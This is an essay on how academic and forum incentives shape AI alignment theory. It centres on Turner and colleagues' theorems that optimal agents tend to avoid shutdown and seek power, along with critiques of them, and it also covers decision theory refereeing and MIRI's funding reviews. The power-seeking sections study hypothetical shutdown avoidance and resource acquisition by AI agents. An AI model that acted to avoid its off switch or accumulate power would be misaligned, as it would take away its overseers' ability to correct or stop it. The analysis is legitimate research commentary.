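Position papers reward persuasive writing, which AI has made much easier to produce. NeurIPS (2026) required these papers to be substantially human-written, allowing AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The rule will be difficult to enforce, and it wouldn't stop a person from writing a provocative paper about a weak idea.

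In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed another new track, for refutations and critiques of earlier papers. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, so an author who publishes a faulty theorem risks little. The award to Reddi and colleagues is only a partial exception, because they proposed a new algorithm as well as refuting the Adam theorem. A dedicated track would give researchers more reason to look for such mistakes and make careless theorems riskier to publish.

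Authors could exploit a track for refutations by attacking famous papers over trivial errors, or by using AI to search thousands of old proofs for mistakes that affect nobody. Reviewers would need to ask whether an error changes a conclusion that people rely on. They would also have to decide what counts as a refutation. If only errors count, the track will penalise false theorems but not true, irrelevant ones. If a critic can also argue that a correct theorem doesn't matter, reviewers will have to judge the theorem's importance, which they already found difficult.

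## Does academic publication push alignment theory towards impressive theorems?

Researchers can post alignment theory on a forum without peer review, so those who also submit it to an academic venue may be shaping it for reviewers. The best-documented case concerns whether AI systems would try to gain power. Some researchers had long argued, mostly informally, that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. They call this instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), published at NeurIPS, turned part of the argument into theorems.

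### Why an agent might avoid its off switch

The theorems describe an agent in a Markov decision process, a simplified world that consists of a set of states. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action together determine the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat at collecting reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so an agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ collects

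$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is patient. In the limit, it cares only about its average reward in the long run, and doesn't mind a few bad states on the way to a good one.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or go through a one-way door to a hall with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. We don't know its reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. A patient robot will head for the best of the four final outcomes. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot goes through the door with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability would be 99/100.

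That calculation takes one line, but it assumes that rewards are independent and identically distributed. Turner and colleagues found a way to drop this assumption. A robot that gets 10 for being off and 3, 2 and 1 for the rooms will press the switch. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them a room gets the 10. The same is true of any four different numbers. By "most" reward functions favouring an action, Turner and colleagues mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action as oppose it. This counts every rearrangement equally, although, as they concede in a footnote, designers may be more likely to choose some than others.

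The paper also defines power, as the average value that an agent could get from a state if it acted optimally:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of an optimal policy for the reward function $R$, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward of the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite for very patient agents. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2 for a patient robot, because 1/2 is the average of one draw. The hall has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

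For agents with any degree of patience, the main theorem requires the futures available after one action to include an exact copy of those available after the other, once states are relabelled. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the places where it could end up. Shutdown is usually one place among many, so most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to be caught by a ghost on the left has thousands of possible endings in other directions. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

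All of this is about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also said they hadn't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### How the paper changed

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* first appeared in December 2019 and had reached its seventh version by June 2021. Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, had explained the work in a LessWrong post that originally stated the tendency without exceptions. The researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner had misinterpreted one of the results, and Shah later became a co-author.

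An appendix to the paper now contains a counterexample. One action leads to a place from which the agent can reach three final outcomes, and another leads more directly to just two of them. If each outcome's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first action has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3). But it is a detour whenever the agent's best outcome is one of the two that the second action can reach, so it is optimal only a third of the time.

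Some claims got weaker. The second version announced a theorem that farsighted agents will usually acquire resources, but by 2021 this had become the conjecture. Other claims got stronger, since early versions covered only certain neutral distributions over reward functions and later ones cover any distribution. Much of the extra formalism comes from this change, and the paper now has 22 numbered definitions in its main text and another 13 in the appendices. The earlier result was simpler partly because it relied on a less believable assumption, though a reader who saw only the final version might suspect that the notation was added to impress reviewers.

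According to Turner, an earlier submission of the paper to NeurIPS got two extremely positive reviews, from reviewers who found the argument persuasive, and one very negative review that identified real shortcomings. He said the authors had since fixed these, and he expected the paper to do well at the next round of conferences. This is an author's summary, and it doesn't show whether the difficulty of the proofs helped. If anything, it suggests that the two favourable reviewers liked the conclusion.

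One forum reader thought that Turner's post had made instrumental convergence rigorous enough to withstand tougher outside scrutiny. Another replied that the idea was very simple, but that they still couldn't understand the paper after hours of reading, and doubted that it would help convince outsiders. Turner replied that most people had understood the important parts.

### Forty hours with the paper

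The most thorough criticism came in 2021, before NeurIPS had accepted the paper, from a forum member named Ofer, who had by then probably spent more than 40 hours reading, discussing and thinking about it (*All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*). Ofer counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and complained that the theorems were complicated statements built on them. Ofer also objected that the paper gave no simple description of the environments its main claim covered, and no reason why proving things about those environments was useful. Ofer worried that the title would lead people to cite the paper as a proof of a central argument about AI risk, and believed that one prominent critic of such arguments had already misread an earlier version as a formalization of instrumental convergence.

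Ofer's counterexample was a one-way street with five positions, the last of which is equivalent to shutdown. At each of the first four, a car can stay forever or drive on to the next, but it can't go back. Suppose again that we draw the rewards independently from one distribution and that the car is very patient. It should stay only if its current position has the highest reward of those it can still reach.

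| Position | Outcomes still open | Probability of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 (shutdown) | 1 | none |

At the start of the street, staying put keeps all five outcomes open, while driving on gives one up for good. With rewards between 0 and 1, staying has a POWER of 5/6 and driving on has 4/5. Yet driving on is optimal for four out of five reward functions, so most of them make the car give up power. Ofer wanted to know which of the paper's conditions this example violated.

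Turner replied that the street example supported the theory, because a patient car that starts at the beginning ends up somewhere other than shutdown with probability 4/5. This is also true, but it concerns where the car ends up, and Ofer was asking about the choice at each position. Turner then gave the missing condition, that the two actions must lead to separate sets of final outcomes. The street doesn't meet it, since a car that stays can still drive on later. He agreed that the paper hadn't stated this principle and needed to. He had concentrated on shutdown because the condition holds there automatically, so he didn't have to use "limited page space" on the details.

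Turner also suggested that Ofer had to borrow the paper's ideas to analyse the street. That seems to overstate how much the theorems contributed. We can get 4/5 just by noticing that each of five random numbers is equally likely to be the largest.

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought the environments were fairly easy to describe, even if nobody had done so formally. For patient agents, they are the ones where some action leads to more possible long-run behaviours than another. Shimi found this intuitive and thought it captured many of the real situations people worry about.

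But the matching has to be exact. Ofer pointed out that if one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random, no strategy can guarantee any particular ending. Death is a certain outcome, but the living player no longer has a certain outcome to match it with, so the theorem doesn't apply. Optimal policies probably still tend to keep Pac-Man alive, and the theorem isn't general enough to cover this case. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy, and leaves "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

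They also argued about an example in the seventh version, which suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase because breaking it removes options. Ofer objected that every reward function that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one. Turner replied that the claim should have been that most agents won't break it *immediately*. The paper now includes that word, but Ofer still disagreed.

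Turner compared asking why the theorems were worth proving to asking someone why they had bought a hammer. He was using the theory regularly, and it had begun to explain what he built it to explain, such as behaviour in SafeLife, a test of whether AI systems cause unwanted side effects. He also thought he had put far more care into his caveats than most authors do. Using a theory to make predictions is a good reason to value it. But SafeLife fits the theorems' conditions only loosely, as Turner admitted, so the general idea about options may have contributed more to his success there than the proofs did.

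### Why study optimal policies?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had a more basic objection, which was that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The optimal human policy for having descendants would probably include being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, and we can learn nothing from that about how people behave. In any world like ours, the optimal policy is impossibly complex, and Ngo compared it to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill only in very simple cases.

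Turner defended optimality as a first step, just as physicists begin with a spherical cow and then ask which features of real cows they need to add. Ngo replied that some simple models leave people understanding less than before, and that optimality was such an extreme assumption that it distorted the problem it was meant to simplify. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could safely predict that AlphaStar, an AI that plays it, wouldn't take over the world.

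Turner had a good answer to part of this. We can sometimes rule out plans that are obviously bad for a very capable agent, even though we can't predict what it will do. If even we can think of something that serves its goals better than being switched off, so can the agent, and it doesn't have to be perfect to act on that. But this assumes the agent has the kind of goals the theorems describe. Ngo suspected that training might produce, for instance, systems that follow rules without planning for outcomes. Turner agreed that it was important which goals systems learn.

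Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening had been a serious error that made his own work much less impactful. In May 2023, he put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental*, the LessWrong post about the theorems. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because it gave a false picture of reward. Reward determines how the computer adjusts a network's parameters during training, but the trained system need not want reward, just as a student who learned French by winning prizes need not want prizes when speaking it.

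He is still proud of the paper and thinks the theorems reveal something about agents that plan with internal goals of their own.

Turner and Tadepalli had already weakened the assumption of optimality in a 2022 sequel, which NeurIPS also accepted. They showed that the original results come from retargetability, meaning that changing an agent's goal redirects its behaviour. Suppose the robot with three rooms and an off switch is a poor planner that considers two of the four outcomes at random and picks the better one. It considers being off half the time and prefers it in half of those cases, so it still goes through the door with probability 3/4. But if training has made a robot press the switch whenever someone asks, whatever its other goals are, rearranging the rewards doesn't change that behaviour, so the theorem doesn't apply.

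The sequel is more relevant because it shifts the question to whether training methods produce retargetable systems, which engineers might investigate. Turner thinks the sequel, unlike the first paper, has a chance of applying to realistic agents. NeurIPS accepted both, so acceptance didn't distinguish the paper whose relevance Turner came to doubt from the one he thought might be useful. The reviewers in 2021, however, could hardly have known what he would think in 2023.

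### Thorstad's five challenges

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, asked in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* whether such theorems support the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad said the argument requires the strong claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

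One of Thorstad's five objections is that the theorems establish a different claim. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and this needn't involve power over people. An agent that regards being off as the best outcome seeks power in this sense by switching itself off. Turner and colleagues themselves wrote that they didn't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking would disempower others.

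Another objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers. Someone choosing how to treat an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we assigned values to these four acts at random, a harmful one would have the highest value with probability 3/4, which is also the probability that the robot avoids its off switch. We don't conclude that most people are dangerous, because their values aren't random. Turner and colleagues noticed the problem, and wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. The argument depends more on whether this is hard than on anything in the proofs, but they discuss it in only two sentences.

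The old lady also illustrates what Thorstad calls amorality. The modelled agents have no moral understanding or motivation, so the results don't cover agents that have either. He adds that the agents in these models are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet simple enough for a basic model of reward to describe.

In his most original objection, which is about how to count outcomes, Thorstad replaces the off switch with a door to Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent might count a different number of sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and there are still three rooms, the best of the 13 outcomes lies in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%. By the reasoning that made agents avoid the off switch, most of them would now choose to enter Dreamland.

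Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two replies, each with a drawback. They can accept the conclusion, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or they can object that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so Dreamland is really just one outcome. But then they have to explain how agents value outcomes, and can no longer reach a conclusion by counting alone.

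The easy fix looks less promising than Thorstad suggests. An AI that retires to Dreamland isn't doing the job its designers built it for, and once they reward it for doing a job, its rewards are no longer random. The second reply is a stronger objection to the theorems. The number of final outcomes in the world depends on how a modeller divides it up, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right way to do that.

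The power-seeking results are still not spurious theorems, because there would be no paper without them. They are more like the proof about hospital beds, which is correct and difficult work that needs a separate argument to connect it to the problem. Turner and colleagues had begun that argument and were candid about several of the gaps.

### A philosophy referee who asked for something else

Academic reviewers don't always reward formalism in alignment theory. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed functional decision theory, a rule for making choices that differs from the usual rules when someone can predict what the chooser will do. In the standard example, an opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars. Causal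 decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because it treats you as choosing what your decision procedure outputs, including when the predictor worked out that output in advance.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and published an edited version of his report on his blog in December 2018. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz wanted to explain why the theory had made so little headway among philosophers and why he thought it was wrong.

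He listed four things that a philosophy paper should do: make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its claims with coherent arguments. None of these requires a harder theorem. He thought this paper met only the first requirement, significance, which critics of formalism say reviewers overlook. His complaints were about exposition, scholarship and argument.

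Schwarz also disputed the claim that people who follow functional decision theory do better. In his example, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the right choice under that theory were to have no children, they would probably never have been born. They would rather be miserable than not exist, so under the theory they should have children, even though they already exist and their choice can't change that. Someone who follows causal decision theory stays childless and is happier.

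The LessWrong user Heighn replied in 2022 that this comparison is unfair because the father follows functional decision theory in particular. If he had followed whatever theory his child follows, people who use functional decision theory would exist and be miserable, while those who use causal decision theory would mostly not exist. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a theory by how well it serves people who are already in a situation or everyone who might have been in it. That question is important for the theory, but more mathematics wouldn't settle it.

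In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the leading journals in the field, published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in which Soares and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein defended functional decision theory. So the rejected paper may have failed mainly because of how it presented the idea. Finding out would require comparing the referees' reports on both papers.

### What theorists say about writing for academics

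Turner's comments suggest that he sought publication partly so he could show his work to prominent AI researchers, a reason that had little to do with a taste for difficulty. In 2019 several well-known AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, argued in public about whether AI systems would seek power. Turner recalls in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that he had wanted to tell them about a paper formalizing the question they were confused by, but that it was too early. He later said he wouldn't send the work to LeCun and others until it had passed peer review.

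Acceptance at NeurIPS is a credential that helps an author in this position persuade sceptics. That gives the author a reason to choose theorems over prose, because outsiders who distrust speculation about AI may take a proof more seriously. This also worried Ofer, who advised against using the paper for outreach even if NeurIPS accepted it. The incentive would exist even if no reviewer cared about difficulty.

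The nine-page limit may also have had an effect. Turner left out the general condition for his theorems partly for lack of space, although he included three and a half pages on the subtleties of his definition of power-seeking in an appendix, which NeurIPS reviewers don't have to read. The limit forces authors to choose between stating another result and explaining when the results apply, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a missing theorem than a missing explanation. But Turner decided what to cut, and he might have left out the general condition even in a longer paper.

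In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complained instead that nearly everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. He thinks publication draws people towards problems that are too easy. This resembles Akerlof's account of economists choosing topics that suit their tools. If Yudkowsky is right, the incentives that other critics blame for an excess of hard theorems could be causing a shortage of them. He gave no count of papers, though, and had long been critical of academic research on the subject.

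The power-seeking paper and the decision theory paper can't show which way academic incentives push on balance. They were submitted in different fields, and they attract attention because their authors and critics wrote so much about them in public. If functional decision theory had been submitted to NeurIPS, reviewers might have asked for theorems or experiments. We also don't know what Turner would have written if he hadn't planned to submit to a conference. He clearly enjoyed the mathematics, and he made the mistake he most regrets, studying optimal policies, in forum discussions as well as in the paper.

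The two cases rule out some simple explanations. An academic referee can recognize an alignment paper's significance and still want better arguments instead of harder proofs. A paper can also pass review at a leading conference after a reader has publicly questioned, at length, why anyone should prove things about these environments. That reader, like Ngo, Kosoy and Shah, raised objections on a forum. But LessWrong's readers had also liked the original post enough to consider it in their annual review of the best writing from 2019, so the forum where the sharpest criticism of the theorems appeared had also helped make them popular.

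## Do alignment forums resist these pressures or replace them with others?

Posts on the alignment forums don't have to satisfy referees, so writers have less reason to add a theorem for show. But they still want readers to like their posts, so they face pressure to suit readers' tastes.

### How a post earns credit

LessWrong users can raise or lower a post's karma with an ordinary or a strong vote. A strong vote from an established user counts several times as much as a newcomer's vote, so people whose writing the community already likes have more influence over which posts gain karma. The front page favours recent posts with high karma, which brings those posts more readers and more votes.

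The Alignment Forum shows a separate score that counts only its members' votes. Some users like this selectiveness because it keeps weak posts out. Others have worried that it could create an old boys' club, since membership depends so heavily on trust.

LessWrong's users also hold an annual review to pick the older posts that have held up best, according to a notice the site attaches to recent posts, including *Announcing ILIAD* (2024). About fifty winners get a prominent place on the site. Posts from 2024 became eligible only at the end of 2025, and this delay gives people time to find out whether they actually used an idea, which a conference reviewer with a few weeks can't do. However, the voters belong to the same community that awarded the karma.

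Karma is worth no money, but some people who fund and hire alignment researchers read the forums. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, spent several years helping to choose grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports independent alignment researchers. For someone without academic publications, a few well-received posts may be their best evidence of ability.

### Nobody has to read anything

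| Pressure | Leading conferences | Alignment forums |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reviewers score originality | No requirement, but recent posts get more attention |
| Difficulty | No separate score, though reviewers may reward it as a contribution | No separate score, and readers can skip what they can't follow |
| Length | Nine pages at NeurIPS, plus appendices | No limit |
| Anonymity | NeurIPS hides the names of authors and reviewers | Names or pseudonyms appear on posts and comments, but votes are secret |
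| Duty to review | Assigned reviewers have to give a verdict | None |
| Later correction | The published version is usually final | Authors can edit, and comments stay open |

The forums have a clear advantage over journals in correcting judgements of relevance. Journals publish corrections when a theorem is false, but they have no routine way for an author to say that a theorem is true but no longer seems to matter. Turner could put that warning on his post about the power-seeking theorems without asking an editor.

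When authors' names are visible, a busy reader may reasonably trust someone who has been right before, but a newcomer with an equally good proof doesn't get that benefit. Critics also have to attach a name to their objections, whereas an anonymous referee can be blunt about a famous author's work.

The most important factor is probably that no one on a forum has a duty to review. A conference averages the scores of a few assigned reviewers, however many people care about the paper, while a forum adds up the votes of everyone who chooses to vote. Suppose 400 people open each of two posts. Sixty give an accessible essay an ordinary vote worth 2 points, for a total of 120. Only ten can follow the proof in a technical post, and all ten give it a strong vote worth 6 points, for a total of 60. The technical post scores half as much, although everyone qualified to judge it gave it the highest mark.

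Now suppose that 40 of the other 390 readers give the technical post an ordinary vote because it looks rigorous. They add 80 points, more than the experts did, and the technical post wins by 140 to 120. Forum voting can therefore penalize or reward difficult mathematics, depending on whether readers upvote posts they don't understand.

LessWrong's posts and scores are public, so a researcher could test whether posts with more equations get more karma, controlling for the author's fame and the post's subject. Comparing LessWrong karma with the separate score from Alignment Forum members would make the test more informative, because members are more likely to be able to check the mathematics. If posts with more equations scored higher on LessWrong but not among members, the equations would probably be impressing readers who couldn't follow them.

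### Room for half-finished ideas

Forums are most useful for ideas that no program committee would accept yet. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), the independent researcher Wei Dai wrote that Dai's best ideas had come from participating in mailing lists and forums, including LessWrong. One of these was updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. Roughly, it tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. The proposal needed very little notation, and it influenced the functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares later tried to publish in a philosophy journal. It was a conceptual contribution in the sense used in the theoretical computer scientists' 2008 statement.

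Dai was still embarrassed to tell people that the work was mostly commenting on other people's posts. So even someone the forums had rewarded felt that real research should look different.

Another researcher replied that this strategy suits alignment because the field is short of good ideas. In many other fields ideas are plentiful, and the most useful contribution is showing that one of them works. This often takes long, solitary effort, which writing comments doesn't require. Dai agreed that the advice wasn't for everyone.

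It is also normal on the forums to ask how a result bears on AI risk, since that risk is why many people read them. A theory reviewer at NeurIPS can accept an assumption because earlier papers made it, while a forum reader like Ofer can keep asking why anyone should prove things about these environments. Forum criticism is also public, as at conferences that publish their reviews, but the discussion can continue for years after a conference would have made its decision.

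Easy publishing can also make authors careless. David Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) urged alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics. One commenter objected that some important technical work is very hard to explain to people with no background or interest in the subject, and that losing it would be terrible. Another thought that people were writing sub-par forum posts, and that reaching outsiders would take much less extra effort if authors aimed for more clarity from the start.

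Some forum users have also encouraged others to put their posts on arXiv, where academic search engines can find them and other papers can cite them. One user logged 89 hours turning a post on the reasons for doing agent foundations into a paper. Much of that time went on further explanation, figures and citations, which the user considered real improvements, unlike adopting a more scholarly style and struggling with page margins. None of this required harder mathematics, so an author can get much of what academic writing offers without catering to a taste for difficulty.

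### Shared assumptions and suggestive words

A habit of asking about AI risk helps only if the community has roughly the right picture of AI risk. Many people joined the forums because arguments about powerful, goal-directed agents persuaded them. They may be as slow to question a model of such agents as reviewers are to question one-night hospital stays. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside challenged the forums' habits in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts that urged safety researchers to learn from how machine learning research makes progress. They posted it on the forums they were criticizing, so dissent was possible. But people who completely reject the shared assumptions have little reason to take part.

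In a 2024 post about suggestive names, Turner warned that terms like "reward" and "optimizer" lead people to conclusions that the technical definitions don't support. Lipton and Steinhardt had made a similar complaint about machine learning papers. The forums give authors another reason to invent such terms, because the inventor of a catchy name gets credit each time it spreads to someone else's post. A reader who points out that no existing system clearly fits the definition is less likely to be remembered for it.

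Few people can read the hardest technical posts on alignment forums. In *Call For Distillers* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked more people to specialize in understanding difficult work and explaining it intuitively. Conferences assign three or four reviewers even to an impenetrable paper, whereas a forum post that is just as hard to read may get no readers. This gives forum authors a strong incentive to write clearly, but it also makes mistakes in a proof less likely to be found.

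### Academics review agent foundations

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which focused mainly on agent foundations. Open Philanthropy's staff found the research hard to assess, so they organized their own peer review by academics.

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months, with some preference for work by newer staff at the funder's request. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Two of the funder's four technical advisors also reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. One of the advisors, Steinhardt, co-wrote the critique of mathiness two years later. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it could make AI safer.

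Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reports on three of the agenda's papers. The organizers, unlike those of NeurIPS or ICLR, asked about difficulty directly. Outside reviewers had to estimate how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results, for example whether a graduate student could do it in a month, and they judged significance separately. The advisors' form marked significance as the most important part and made comments on difficulty optional.

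*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* is about software that has to trust its own successors. A program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe, and that version must then be able to check its own successor, and so on. Gödel proved that a consistent logical system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't straightforwardly trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got around this by assuming that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. With enough of these assumptions, a program can trust a successor that can itself trust one generation fewer, and so on down to zero. They also wrote software that generates the necessary proofs.

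The other two papers were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a computer could in principle work out. Nobody knows whether the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is 7, so a probability of about 1/10 seems reasonable. But standard probability theory requires 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π. *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that they increasingly respect the logical relationships between them. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* describes a way to learn from patterns in the results of computations, even if those results take longer and longer to arrive.

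Before the reviews, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, predicted how outside reviewers would rate the papers. His predictions appear in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Paper | Predicted chance of bad / middling / good | Outside reviewers on difficulty | Outside reviewers on significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% / 65% / 10% | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need under a year | An important milestone, but no worked example of self-updating software |
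| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | No estimate | One found it not very interesting, and the other was not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | A day or two for a good graduate student, or a couple of weeks for an expert plus a month or two to write it up correctly | One found it vaguely relevant, and the other saw no significance |

The two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* roughly agreed that it wasn't significant but gave very different estimates of its difficulty. We would expect the reverse if difficulty were easier to judge than importance. This is only one paper, though, and the longer estimate came from the reviewer who had found gaps in the main proof and allowed time for fixing them.

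The reviews also show that people can judge difficulty and relevance separately. One advisor thought *Proof-Producing Reflection* was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". The advisor expected future AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems about the world, and thought there were easier ways around the problem if it ever arose.

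The advisor who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* came closer to mixing technical merit with relevance to safety. Asked how promising the work was for AI safety, the advisor rated it low because its technical contribution was too small. That could be a legitimate reason, since a paper that adds little to existing knowledge is unlikely to help. But a reviewer applying the same standard could also mark down a simple result that mattered.

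The outside academics mostly complained about relevance. One asked why the properties in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and pointed out that the method's running time grows double-exponentially. Another found it almost self-defeating to use unlimited computing power to answer a question that arises because computing power is limited. These reviewers did not ask for harder mathematics, but they judged relevance by the standards of their own fields, where a good method has to be reasonably fast.

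Open Philanthropy concluded that the agent foundations work it reviewed was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of *Proof-Producing Reflection*. Its staff would expect roughly the same output from a bright graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. They tentatively judged that agent foundations had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research they might fund. The advisors strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, a scenario that looks much more likely now than it did then.

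The funder nevertheless recommended a grant of $500,000, smaller than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. Its reasons included uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and the value of having some researchers with unusual views. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it.

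### MIRI's reply

Soares accepted many of the criticisms and agreed with almost all of the harshest review of *Asymptotic Convergence*. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called its result incorrect, but after the reviewer found the gaps, MIRI posted clarifications and updated the paper. The paper was already public by then, but the gaps had remained until a reviewer with the right expertise was commissioned to read it closely.

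He disagreed more about what the papers were for. MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and the existing ideal methods of prediction can't run on any computer, so he considered even a very slow method progress. He also thought *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were interesting mainly as a pair, because the simplest ways of achieving their goals conflicted. Trying to reconcile them led MIRI's researchers to logical induction, a method that sets probabilities like prices in a betting market. Roughly, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. Reviewers who read one paper at a time were likely to miss this connection.

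These points reflected a deeper disagreement about AI, which no estimate of a proof's difficulty could have settled. Soares thought that advanced AI would be very hard to make safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could change what kind of AI people built first. The funder's advisors were less convinced.

Yudkowsky had warned before the reviews against looking for difficulty. In an email that Soares included with his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that proofs resembling "costly signals of intelligence" showed where MIRI was still confused. He expected useful safety techniques to have simple cores that fit in about three paragraphs and that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. The 2008 statement on conceptual contributions expressed the same worry about theoretical computer science.

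This defence makes the research hard to evaluate. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence of failure, but donors still need to know what would count as strong evidence. One critic complained that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group, especially as Dewey had spent so long trying to understand the research. Soares replied that there had been an honest miscommunication about which papers suited an external review, and admitted that he should have checked more often whether Dewey had understood him.

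The funder's position changed the next year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, an annual rate two and a half times the 2016 grant. According to MIRI's announcement, one reason was that a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. Admiration for a technical result may have helped MIRI more than any new argument for relevance, though the funder had other reasons too.

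### Research behind closed doors

MIRI then withheld much of its research from both kinds of judge. Its *2018 update* (2018) announced that new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay private unless staff decided to release them. Its *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as applying to its research overall. MIRI did this partly because it worried that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It still made exceptions, and in 2021 MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant publicly posted a new mathematical framework for reasoning about time and causation.

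Researchers who don't publish have no reason to impress referees or collect karma, but they also lose outsiders who might find a gap in a proof or question its purpose. One forum user thought this loss was small, because few outsiders besides Christiano, Dai and Stuart Armstrong had engaged much with MIRI's work even when it was public. The experience with *Asymptotic Convergence*, however, suggests that open work gets careful checking when someone arranges and pays for it.

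At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that it was looking for a new direction. Because most of that work was private, other researchers could learn little from the failure. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, since its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That decision may have had nothing to do with referees or forum voters. But when MIRI closed its agent foundations team later that year, the remaining theorists lost a major employer that didn't depend on academic credentials.

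### Paying people to read carefully

Several researchers have since tried to combine forums with peer review. ILIAD, an alignment conference with a mathematical focus, first met in 2024 and drew about 120 people. *Announcing ILIADIII* (2026) invited applications for the third meeting, in August 2026. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent existing work, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, avoid the hard problems and care too much about the trappings of scholarship. The conference's organizers saw a lot of truth in both views.

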